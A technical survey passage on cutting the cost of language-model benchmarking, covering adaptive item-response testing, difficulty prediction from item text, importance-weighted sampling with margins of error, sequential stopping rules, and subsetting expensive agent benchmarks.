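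The choice of item depends on discrimination as well as difficulty. At the second step, item D's difficulty was closest to the estimate of 0.49, but its low discrimination limited its information to 0.16 units, so the software chose E.

After four answers, the estimate is still very rough, but this bank has no highly informative items left. The most informative remaining item is H, which the model has only a 10% chance of passing. An adaptive test therefore needs a bank with many items at every level of difficulty.

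A model that failed item C would have gone on to item B, and so taken a different test. Since both models would end up passing about half of their items, their raw scores would be a poor guide to which was better. Their ability estimates are still comparable because they account for item difficulty, provided the fitted difficulties are right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. On each of 22 datasets, they took a model left out of the fitting and scored it on 50 easy subsets and 50 hard ones, each with 100 items. The ability estimates clustered around the value from the full dataset, while the average scores were often far from it.

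### Fluid Benchmarking: testing a model during training

It is hard to evaluate a model in training with a fixed subset, because the model starts out barely better than guessing and may end up passing most items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to this problem. They fitted a two-parameter model with a single ability to each of the six benchmarks of the old Open LLM Leaderboard, using results from 102 source models. They left out fine-tuned and merged models, which form clusters of near-copies, and all relatives of the models they planned to test.

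They also tried fitting one ability to all six benchmarks together, but this hid a decline in one of the test models. Amber-6.7B got worse at TruthfulQA during training, but its estimated ability rose.

The test models were six open models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, each with between 61 and 94 checkpoints. Fluid Benchmarking runs a fixed number of items on each checkpoint and reports the estimated ability as the score. The team judged the scores in three ways:

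- Validity is how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank by accuracy on a related one, such as ARC and MMLU. The measure is the average distance between the two ranks.
- Variance is how much the score jumps between checkpoints. The measure adds up the sizes of all the changes from one checkpoint to the next and divides by the net change over the whole run, so a steady rise scores about 1.
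- Saturation is whether the score stops reflecting further training. The measure is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores, which is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before.

To separate the effect of the ability scale from the effect of adaptive selection, the team also estimated abilities from random items.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
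|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation between checkpoints (lower is better) | Random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
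| Correlation with training order (higher is better) | Random items, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| | Random items, ability | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Most of the gain in validity comes from scoring models by ability instead of accuracy. With 100 random items, this change cut the rank distance from 16.9 to 10.6. Choosing the items adaptively cut it further, to 8.7. Adaptive selection caused most of the drop in variation, from 17.8 to 6.1.

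The comparison with fixed subsets shows the same pattern. Each cell gives the fixed subset's result first, then the result for Fluid Benchmarking with the same number of items.

| Fixed subset | Items per benchmark | Rank distance | Variation | Correlation with training order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 50 | 15.2 / 8.8 | 19.1 / 6.5 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 / 8.7 | 30.5 / 6.1 | 0.69 / 0.85 |
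| metabench | 143 (average) | 8.7 / 8.6 | 17.9 / 5.5 | 0.79 / 0.85 |

Metabench's validity was practically as good. But scores on tinyBenchmarks varied more between checkpoints than scores on random items. Lovish Madaan and colleagues had earlier criticised item response theory for adding this kind of noise. Hofmann and colleagues confirm the problem for fixed subsets, but their results suggest that it comes from fixing the items rather than from the theory.

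The variation figures warrant some caution. Accuracy on the full benchmark had a variation of 23.8, more than twice the figure for 500 random items, even though a full run has no sampling error. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change over the training run, which can be tiny when a model barely improves. With 100 random items, variation was 49.7 on MMLU but only 3.8 on HellaSwag. Fluid Benchmarking still had the lowest variation on every benchmark, but its advantage was much smaller on HellaSwag (2.0 against 3.8).

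Late in training, estimated ability can show progress that accuracy does not. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability kept rising. Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. On average, 100 randomly drawn MMLU items included 0.75 mislabelled ones, while an adaptive test of the same length included 0.01.

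The number of items a test needs changes during training. The team tried a stopping rule for OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag that ended each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Tests needed about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed-length test would have used too many items at the start or too few midway through.

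### ATLAS: stopping at a chosen precision

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method that includes such a stopping rule and applies it to finished models. ATLAS uses a three-parameter item response model, which allows for lucky guesses. For each of five benchmarks, the team fitted it to the answers of between 3,467 and 4,680 language models. Fitting thousands of items at once would take too much computation, so the team divided each bank into groups of at least 100 items and fitted each group separately. The same language models had answered every group, so the team could put all the difficulties on one scale by matching the average and spread of those models' abilities across groups.

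Each test uses 30 to 500 items. Within those limits, it stops when the standard error reaches a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The table compares results for the strictest target, 0.1, with results from 100 random items. Ability estimates are judged against the estimate from the whole bank. Accuracy errors are in percentage points, and both methods use the same p-IRT formula to estimate full scores.

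| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Ability error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.103 | 0.064 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.240 | 0.157 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.183 | 0.084 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

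ATLAS estimated ability at least as well as a random sample of 100 items did on every benchmark, and it used fewer items. Its accuracy estimates were slightly worse than the random sample's on TruthfulQA and ARC and clearly worse on GSM8K. ATLAS chooses items to measure ability, so a tester who wants the ordinary benchmark score benefits less from it.

A standard error of 0.1 should mean an average error of about 0.08. The actual average error on HellaSwag was twice that, but it fell to 0.09 when Li and colleagues calculated the whole-bank abilities with the same kind of estimate as the adaptive test. With the same change, the error on WinoGrande and GSM8K was still about 0.14. The stopping rule relies on the fitted item parameters, so when they are wrong, a test can stop before reaching the reported precision.

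Adaptive tests also tend to overuse some items. Tests that start from an ability of 0 and always pick the most informative item all begin with the same item, and models of similar ability then get many of the same items. A few items therefore appear in many tests, which makes them more likely to leak into training data. To reduce this overlap, ATLAS draws each item after the first at random from the five most informative ones. Some overlap remains. On HellaSwag, two tests shared 11% of their items on average, whereas two random draws of 41 items from a bank of 5,600 would share less than 1%.

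The fitted parameters transferred fairly well to unfamiliar models. On ARC, excluding all 321 Mixtral-family models from the fitting raised the accuracy error from about 3 points to 4.5. The error was about the same when the team fitted the parameters to models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones.

### Equal accuracy, different ability

On WinoGrande, ATLAS estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 for two models that both had an accuracy of 83.3%. The first did better on the harder items and the second on the easier ones.

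In the two-parameter model, the credit for a correct answer depends on the item's discrimination, not its difficulty. Suppose a test has an easy item with difficulty −1 and discrimination 1, and a hard item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A language model that passes only the easy item has a maximum-likelihood ability of 0.05, and one that passes only the hard item has an ability of 1.11. If the two discriminations were swapped, the model that passed the easy item would get the higher ability. In the WinoGrande example, the harder items tended to discriminate more.

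The simplest way to avoid this disagreement is to use the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination. Models that take the same items then rank in the same order by ability as by average score. In a blog post about their method, Truong and colleagues illustrate this with Civil Comments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, where the two measures had a correlation of 0.99. But with the Rasch model, the test can no longer favour items that separate models sharply.

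Li and colleagues argue that the disagreement is useful because ability is the more stable measure. They split each benchmark into random halves and ranked the models on each half, by ability and by accuracy. The correlation between the two halves' rankings was higher for ability than for accuracy on all five benchmarks, though the gain ranged from 0.038 on WinoGrande to 0.002 on HellaSwag. Rankings by ability also agreed better across related tests. The correlation between college and high-school chemistry questions from MMLU was 0.90 for ability and 0.44 for accuracy.

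This is good evidence that weighting items by discrimination removes noise, but the weighting also changes what the score measures. An examiner may include a first-aid question because every doctor should know the answer, and its importance does not depend on how well it separates strong models from weak ones. For a pass mark or a comparison with published scores, a tester still needs the model's accuracy.

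### A medical test calibrated on students

Item parameters can also be fitted to human answers. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a secure bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam for medical students, with parameters fitted to the answers of more than 40,000 students. They ran 38 models on the whole bank and then on an adaptive test with a random first item. Because the bank is private, the models are less likely to have seen the questions in training.

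The team first chose a stopping rule by simulating 3,600 test-takers. To reach a standard error of 0.316, the adaptive test needed 58 items on average and random selection needed 89. Adaptive selection therefore saved about a third of the items. The rest of the reduction from 2,815 items came from accepting a less precise estimate.

The real models needed 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank. Ability estimates from the short test had a correlation of 0.988 with those from the full bank, and both ranked all 38 models in the same order. The identical ranking is surprising, and another team would be unlikely to reproduce it, because about half of the neighbouring pairs in the ranking were less than 0.05 apart on the full bank and a test with a standard error of about 0.3 should have swapped some of them.

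The average number of tokens per model fell from 1.77 million to about 30,000, and the average time from nearly seven hours to 8.4 minutes. The saving in time is less certain than the saving in tokens, because an adaptive test needs each answer before it can choose the next item. A tester who ran the full bank 100 items at a time, at the same average speed per item, would finish in about four minutes. Multistage testing reduces the waiting by choosing a block of items at each step instead of a single one. A developer with many checkpoints can also test them in parallel.

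The strongest models needed the longest tests. OpenAI's o1 had an ability of 2.25 on the full bank, above the hardest item's difficulty of 1.44, and it took 73 items. Models with abilities near 0.2 took 23. o1 passed 90% of its items, rather than the half expected in an adaptive test, because the bank had no items hard enough for it.

An adaptive test also rarely returns to easy questions once a model has done well. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can answer complex medical questions while missing basic facts that matter for patient safety. They suggest adding to the adaptive test a set of safety questions that every model must pass, and they say that their test does not replace a separate safety evaluation.

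### Predicting difficulty from the text of an item

Few benchmarks come with answers from 40,000 students, and running many source models on every new item is expensive. Truong and colleagues reduce this cost by predicting an item's difficulty from its text, which they call amortised calibration. Llama 3 8B, an open language model, turns each question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e_j$. A linear formula then converts these into a difficulty:

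$$\hat z_j = w^{\top}e_j + c.$$

The fitting procedure chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ so that the predicted difficulties, put into the Rasch model, make the source models' answers as likely as possible. This does not require known difficulties. After fitting, the difficulty of a new item can be estimated with one pass through Llama, without running the source models.

The final version of the study covers 183 models and 78,712 questions from 22 HELM datasets. Predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question, including on held-out questions. This is more encouraging than the earlier results from clustering questions by their text, perhaps because the formula learns which features of a text predict difficulty, whereas clustering treats all kinds of similarity alike.

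To fill gaps in a bank's range of difficulty, the team also trained a second Llama model to write new questions. Its input is a description of the dataset and a target difficulty. After learning from existing questions, it received further training by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer a question's predicted difficulty came to the target:

$$r = -\,|\hat z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{target}}|.$$

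For each target difficulty, the generator writes 64 questions and the software keeps the closest match. The average gap between predicted and target difficulty was 0.15 on test inputs. However, the same predictor supplied both the reward and the measurement, so this result shows that the generator can write questions with predicted difficulty close to the target, but not that the questions are as hard for language models as intended.

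A test with real models gives better evidence. Truong and colleagues generated two banks of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and ran 35 models on them. For the eight models left out of the calibration, abilities estimated from generated and original questions correlated at 0.81. The agreement is fairly good, but eight models are a small sample. AIR-Bench also suits the method because a language model grades the responses, whereas a generated maths problem would need a correct answer key as well. Truong and colleagues recommend that human experts review the generated questions.

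Truong and colleagues report that adaptive selection reduced the number of questions needed by 50% on average and by up to 82%. Their preprint gives slightly higher figures, which come from 200 simulated test-takers whose answers follow the Rasch model exactly, so the reduction may be smaller for real models. The team has added adaptive testing for the 22 datasets to HELM.

### Learning which item to run next

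*Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces item response theory with two neural networks. The first takes the text of the items already run and the target's scores on them, predicts the target's scores on all the other items, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The second network chooses the next item. It is trained on models whose full results are known, and its reward after each choice is the improvement in the first network's predictions. The final result combines the real and predicted scores, so it estimates the ordinary benchmark score rather than the target's ability.

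The table gives the average error in percentage points. The first two error columns are for items drawn at random, with and without the prediction network.

| Benchmark | Items run | Random items, plain average | Random items, prediction network | Learned selection, prediction network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| HELM Lite | 200 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
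| MMLU | 100 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

As with SparseEval, most of the improvement usually comes from the prediction rule. On MMLU, the prediction network cut the error by 2.4 points, and learned selection cut it by another 0.5. With the 100 MMLU items from tinyBenchmarks, the same network had an error of 1.6 points, so choosing items separately for each model reduced the error by only 0.3 points compared with a good fixed subset. On Chatbot Arena, where the data covered only six models, the prediction network made estimates from random items less accurate.

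Adapting to the target does not always help. Li and colleagues also tried always running the item with the most uncertain prediction, or always the one expected to reveal most about the target overall. Both rules did worse than learned selection because they explored too narrow a range of items.

Learned selection remained the best of the methods when the target models were unlike the source models, for instance when the team trained the networks on proprietary models and tested open ones, but it needed more items to reach the same error. It can also choose items that no model has answered before, because it works from their text. When the team hid all earlier results for 15 of MMLU's 57 subjects, learned selection still had the lowest error, although its error was higher than when it had all the results.

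## Sampling with known probabilities to get an honest margin of error

A tester can't know from an average error of 2 points on past models how far off the estimate will be for the next one. On the unfamiliar DeepSeek family, for instance, SparseEval's largest error was more than twice its average, and a tester can't identify such a large error from a new model's answers to a hand-picked subset. A plain random draw has a larger average error, but the tester can calculate its margin of error from the draw itself, for any model. The tester can keep this advantage and still use fewer questions by drawing them at random with unequal probabilities, as long as the tester sets and records those probabilities.

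### Importance weighting

Let $Y_i$ be the target's score on item $i$, and $Z$ its average over all $N$ items. The tester draws an item $I$, where item $i$ has probability $q_i$, and records

$$\frac{Y_I}{N q_I}.$$

Under uniform sampling every $q_i$ is $1/N$ and the weight $1/(Nq_i)$ is 1. An item with twice that probability gets half the weight. The expected value of one draw is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\cdot\frac{Y_i}{N q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i = Z.$$

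The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated draws. The average of $n$ draws is also unbiased. Both results hold as long as the tester knows the probabilities and none of them is zero, regardless of how closely the target resembles earlier models.

The choice of probabilities does affect how much the estimate varies. With $n$ independent draws, its variance is

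$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Y_i^2}{q_i} - Z^2\right).$$

Suppose a benchmark has 800 easy items, of which the model fails 16 (2%), and 200 uncertain items, of which it fails 100 (50%). Its true failure rate is 11.6%. Before each draw, the tester flips a coin to choose a group, then picks an item from that group at random. Each easy item has a 1/1,600 chance of being drawn and a weight of 1.6, while each uncertain item has a 1/400 chance and a weight of 0.4. In 100 draws, the tester expects one failure among 50 easy items and 25 among 50 uncertain ones. The unweighted failure rate would be 26%, but the weighted rate is (1 × 1.6 + 25 × 0.4)/100, or 11.6%.

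With 100 uniform draws, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The coin flip lowers it to 2.3, which would take about 200 uniform draws.

This gain depends on counting failures. If the tester counts correct answers instead, the coin flip raises the standard error to 7.2 points. Almost every easy item drawn then adds 1.6 to the total, so the estimate varies with how many easy items are drawn. Accuracy and failure rate give the same information, so a good method should not depend on which one the tester counts. Subtracting a prediction from each result removes the problem.

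### Predicting every item, then correcting the predictions

Suppose past results provide a predicted chance of success $\hat p_i$ for each item. The tester averages the predictions over the whole benchmark, runs a random sample of items, and adds the weighted average of the prediction errors on that sample:

$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{Y_{I_t}-\hat p_{I_t}}{N q_{I_t}}.$$

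The same cancellation as before makes the expected value of the second term equal to the average of $Y_i - \hat p_i$ over all items. That average is $Z$ minus the first term, so the sum is unbiased however poor the predictions are.

In the example above, let the predictions be 98% for every easy item and 50% for every uncertain one. The standard errors for 100 draws, in percentage points, are:

| | Uniform draws | Half the draws from the uncertain group |
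|---|---|---|
| Counting failures, no prediction | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Counting correct answers, no prediction | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Prediction plus correction, counting either | 2.6 | 2.1 |

If the predictions for a new model are 5 points too high on average, those for the sampled items are also about 5 points too high, and the second term subtracts the excess. The p-IRT estimator has no such correction, so systematic errors in its predictions carry over to the score.

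A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise. With uniform draws, the estimate's variance is the variance of the prediction errors divided by $n$. For a model with 70% accuracy and 100 draws, the standard error is 4.6 points without predictions and 3.2 points with predictions whose errors have a variance of 0.10. A predictor that gave the wrong result on every item would raise it to 9.2 points. The resulting interval would be nearly useless, but it would still contain the true score about as often as its confidence level states.

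*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) protects against this by multiplying the predictions by a factor estimated from the data. The factor goes to zero when predictions and results are unrelated, which leaves the plain average. If the benchmark is much larger than the sample, the best factor reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ times that of the plain average, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and results. A correlation of 0.7 therefore roughly halves the number of items needed for the same margin of error.

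The predictor fills in the gaps in a response matrix using the target's answers so far. A target may resemble one source model on maths questions and another on creative writing, and the predictor can learn to weight the source models accordingly. A predictor trained on the target's answers can fit those answers too closely, which makes its errors on them look too small. The method therefore splits the tested items into groups and measures the errors on each group with a predictor trained without that group. On five text-generation benchmarks, the confidence intervals were up to 30% narrower than those from a plain random sample. Achieving a 30% reduction with plain random sampling would require about twice as many items.

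### Choosing the next item without losing the guarantee

CollabEval draws its items independently of their content. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) combines prediction plus correction with adaptive selection in a method called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ).

The method starts with a factor model of past results, which predicts answers from a list of abilities for each language model and a matching list of weights for each item, much as tinyBenchmarks does. The factor model can be fitted to a response matrix with many gaps. The software initially gives a new language model the average abilities of the source models, along with a measure of the uncertainty in those estimates. After each answer, it updates both and recalculates the predictions for all items.

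Two considerations determine the probabilities for the next draw. The first is variance. If the predictions were exactly right, the variance of one draw would be proportional to

$$\sum_i \frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{q_i}.$$

Minimising this, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}.$$

An item with a 50% chance of success is then 3.6 times as likely to be drawn as one with a 98% chance. In the earlier example, the uncertain group would get 47% of the draws, so the coin flip was close to ideal.

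Early in a test, however, the predictions for the new model are poor. FAQ therefore also favours items whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about the overall score by improving the estimate of the model's abilities. This preference shrinks to zero as the test proceeds. FAQ also spreads a share of the probability, typically at least 5%, evenly over the whole benchmark. With a 5% share, no prediction error can get a weight above 20.

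The estimate stays unbiased even though the probabilities and predictions change after every answer. At each step they depend only on earlier answers, so the cancellation still works for the next draw. With $n$ draws and an estimated standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ for a single step, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat Z \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this interval contains the full-benchmark score about 95% of the time once $n$ is large. The guarantee applies to each model separately. It doesn't require the factor model to be right or the items to be typical of any wider population, because the only randomness is in which items the tester draws.

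The guarantee holds only once $n$ is large. A standard inequality would give a guarantee for any sample size, but with 1,200 draws its interval would extend 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to be useful. The evidence that the margin of error is reliable for realistic samples therefore comes partly from experiments.

FAQ can also draw the same item twice. Wu and colleagues tried excluding items already used while keeping the same formulas. At moderate and large sample sizes, the intervals then contained the true score well under 95% of the time, because the recorded probabilities no longer matched the actual ones. The estimates were hardly more accurate.

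### How many items it saves

Wu and colleagues collected results for about 4,400 models from the newer version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used the older half as source models and the newer half as targets. One test used MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, and the other combined five benchmarks totaling 9,574 items. They ran 100 trials for every target at each of ten sample sizes, from 2.5% to 25% of the items.

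When past results were complete, FAQ's intervals were as narrow as those from four to five times as many uniform draws. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 draws gave intervals as narrow as about 7,500 uniform draws did. The intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than 1 percentage point at the smallest sample sizes.

The fivefold figure probably overstates the method's advantage. Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling assumes that each item enters the sample independently and that the tester divides the number of correct answers by the planned sample size instead of the actual one. For a model with 35% accuracy, an ordinary average over a fixed number of random items needs only 65% as many items for the same precision. If the reported savings use that formula, a fivefold saving would be a little over threefold against the ordinary average. In a more demanding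 comparison, the team tested FAQ against several other unbiased methods, some of which predict each result from the item's average among source models. The team picked the best of these after seeing the results, and FAQ still did as well as that method would with 1.8 to 2.4 times as many items.

The savings depend on how well past results predict the new model. The table gives results on the five-benchmark suite with a sample of 7.5%, or about 720 draws:

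| Test | Uniform draws needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| Quarter of targets with the best initial predictions | 5.4 times as many |
| Quarter of targets with the worst initial predictions | 2.6 times as many |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ targets, with 131 models of that family removed from the sources | 3.3 times as many |
| All targets, with the newest half of the sources removed | 3.6 times as many |

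Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true score, stayed within 0.6 points of 95% in every row. A bad predictor makes the intervals wider, but they still contain the true score at close to the stated rate.

A new benchmark has no past results. For GPQA, Wu and colleagues borrowed each question's weights from MMLU-Pro questions with similar text, and the saving was at most 1.3-fold. Without any source of predictions, FAQ can't be expected to beat uniform sampling. It also has the delays of other adaptive tests, and tuning its settings takes extra runs on other models. An older method goes through the items in a fixed order and decides at random whether to test each one. With the same factor model, it eventually gave narrower intervals than FAQ for samples above roughly a tenth of the benchmark, probably because of FAQ's repeated draws and uneven weights.

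### Active testing with a second model as guide

Predictions can also come from another language model instead of a response matrix. In active testing, correct answers are usually scarce, for example because human experts have to supply them. The tester uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct answer to each question, then requests the actual answers mostly for questions on which the target model is likely to do badly.

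Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after every new label, which is impractical for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, give the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never update it. They estimate the target's average loss instead of its accuracy, where the loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability the target gave to the correct answer. They draw questions with probability proportional to the loss the surrogate predicts for the target.

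Unlike FAQ, this method draws each question at most once, so its weights have to account for the shrinking pool. If the tester labels $n$ of $N$ questions, the loss on the $m$-th one gets the weight

$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability that the tester gave that question at step $m$. There are $N-m+1$ questions left at that point, so equal probabilities make every weight 1 and the estimate becomes a plain average. The weighted average is unbiased for any other positive probabilities.

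On four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the error was typically 32% lower than with uniform sampling. Berrada and colleagues measure squared error, so uniform sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match this. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion, and the tester didn't need to run the target on the whole pool to choose the questions. On MMLU, the method beat uniform sampling in most cases, though not for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with examples in its prompt.

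An existing benchmark already has labels, so the aim is to run the target model on fewer questions. Berrada and colleagues tested this case too, sampling questions more often when the surrogate's own loss on them was high. This was better than uniform sampling on three of the four tasks and about equal on the other.

The method failed on film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target. Of the 45 reviews on which the target had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. A confident surrogate predicts little loss on a mislabelled review, so the method rarely selects it. When it is selected, its large loss is multiplied by a large weight. The estimate is still unbiased, but a few such draws can dominate it. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem, and the weaker surrogate had worked well even with them included.

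Berrada and colleagues also estimate the size of the error from a single run, by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. This method has no theoretical guarantee, because each draw depends on the ones before it. Their approximate 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time.

### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary interval

A tester may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not allow this, because its 5% chance of missing the true value applies to one sample size chosen in advance, and each extra check adds another chance of error. If two models are equally good and a tester compares them after each of five equal batches, the chance of wrongly declaring a difference at some point is about 14%, rising to about 19% with ten batches. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences*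 (2021) describes such peeking as a well-known form of "p-hacking". FAQ's interval has the same restriction, so its user has to fix the number of draws beforehand.

An anytime-valid interval, also called a confidence sequence, remains valid however often the tester checks it. If $C_t$ is the interval after $t$ items, the requirement at the 95% level is

$$P(Z \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \geq 0.95.$$

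There is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true score, so the interval at which the tester chooses to stop has at least a 95% probability of containing it.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs such intervals for random draws from a finite set, such as a benchmark. The tester starts with a prior probability for each possible number of correct answers and updates it after each item. The interval excludes a number once its prior probability is at least 20 times its updated probability.

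This works because, at the true number, the ratio of prior to updated probability behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. The true number therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out of the interval. A poor choice of prior widens the interval but does not invalidate it.

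In one demonstration, an urn held 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the intervals for the two colours no longer overlapped. Similarly, a tester who only wants to know whether a model passes more than half of 1,000 items could stop after a few dozen.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines anytime-valid intervals with predictions and unequal sampling probabilities, using the same factor model as FAQ. No way of choosing items was best in all the simulations, and uniform draws were often competitive. One reason is that the paper's simpler construction uses imaginary bets against each possible score, and these bets must be small enough that no single result can put the bettor in debt. When some items have very low probabilities, their weights are very large, so every bet has to be tiny and evidence builds up slowly.

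### What early stopping saves

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses group sequential testing, an older technique from clinical trials. The tester fixes the number of checks in advance and applies a stricter standard at each one than a single check would need, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. With five checks, for example, a difference has to exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The tester cannot add checks later, as an anytime-valid interval would allow, but the method needs no past results.

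Arviv and colleagues applied it to results for 206 vision-language models on six datasets with about 14,400 items in total. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took 20% of the items. An interval of ±2 points took about 30%, and ±1.5 points about half. Even the full benchmark left an interval of about ±1.35 points because they, like Miller, treat the items as a sample from a wider population of questions. FAQ's interval covers only the score on the benchmark itself.

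In a test of 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, each comparison stopped when the difference became statistically significant. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the items, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used all of them. Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. About 24% of all pairs remained undecided at the end of the benchmark.

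A fixed sample of 1,200 items separated only 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential method. The comparison is tilted toward the sequential method because it could use up to twelve times as many items on a difficult pair. Its practical advantage is that it uses few items on easy pairs, leaving more for the others.

For many decisions, a difference of 1 point doesn't matter. Arviv and colleagues therefore added a rule that stops the test once there is enough confidence that two models differ by no more than 2 points. Nearly equal pairs, which had needed the most items, then needed far fewer. A developer screening many models can also set a minimum score. With a minimum of 60 points and a target precision of ±2 points for the models above it, testing all 206 models took 30% of the items, compared with 50% without the minimum.

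## Expensive agent tasks and whole suites of benchmarks

Halving an agent benchmark can save a developer hundreds of dollars, compared with perhaps a few dollars for a multiple-choice test. One attempt at an agent task can take hours and many calls to the model. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, one task from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the agent. A single run of GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, cost up to $2,829.

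Most of the methods described so far are hard to apply to agent benchmarks because there is so little data. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) collected results for ten agent benchmarks, each with 45 to 607 tasks and complete results for 12 to 101 agents. Metabench, by comparison, used more than 5,000 models and 28,632 items.

When a benchmark has few tasks, even a large share of them gives only a rough estimate. One percent of MMLU is 140 questions, but half of a 50-task benchmark is only 25 tasks. If an agent completes half of all 50 tasks, its score on a random 25 of them would have a standard error of 7 points.

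Results from only a few agents give little information about what each task measures. If 13 agents have attempted a task that such agents complete half the time, its observed pass rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A two-parameter item response model would have to estimate both the task's difficulty and its discrimination from those 13 results.

The delays of adaptive testing also matter more here. Forty one-hour tasks take an hour in parallel, but 40 hours one after another.

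### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga) proposes a rule that needs only one number per task, the share of earlier agents that completed it. The tester keeps the tasks where that share is between 30% and 70%, and runs new agents only on those. Ndzomga bases the rule on Fisher information, which peaks at a 50% chance of success.

Ndzomga tested the rule on eight benchmarks, choosing tasks without using the results of the agents being tested. The table gives the rank correlation between agents' rankings on the chosen tasks and on the full benchmark, averaged over several ways of splitting the agents. The random subsets had as many tasks as the chosen subsets, and the last column shows the worst result from any of 100 random draws under any split.

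| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Middling tasks | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 77 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 50 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 81 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
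| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 27 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
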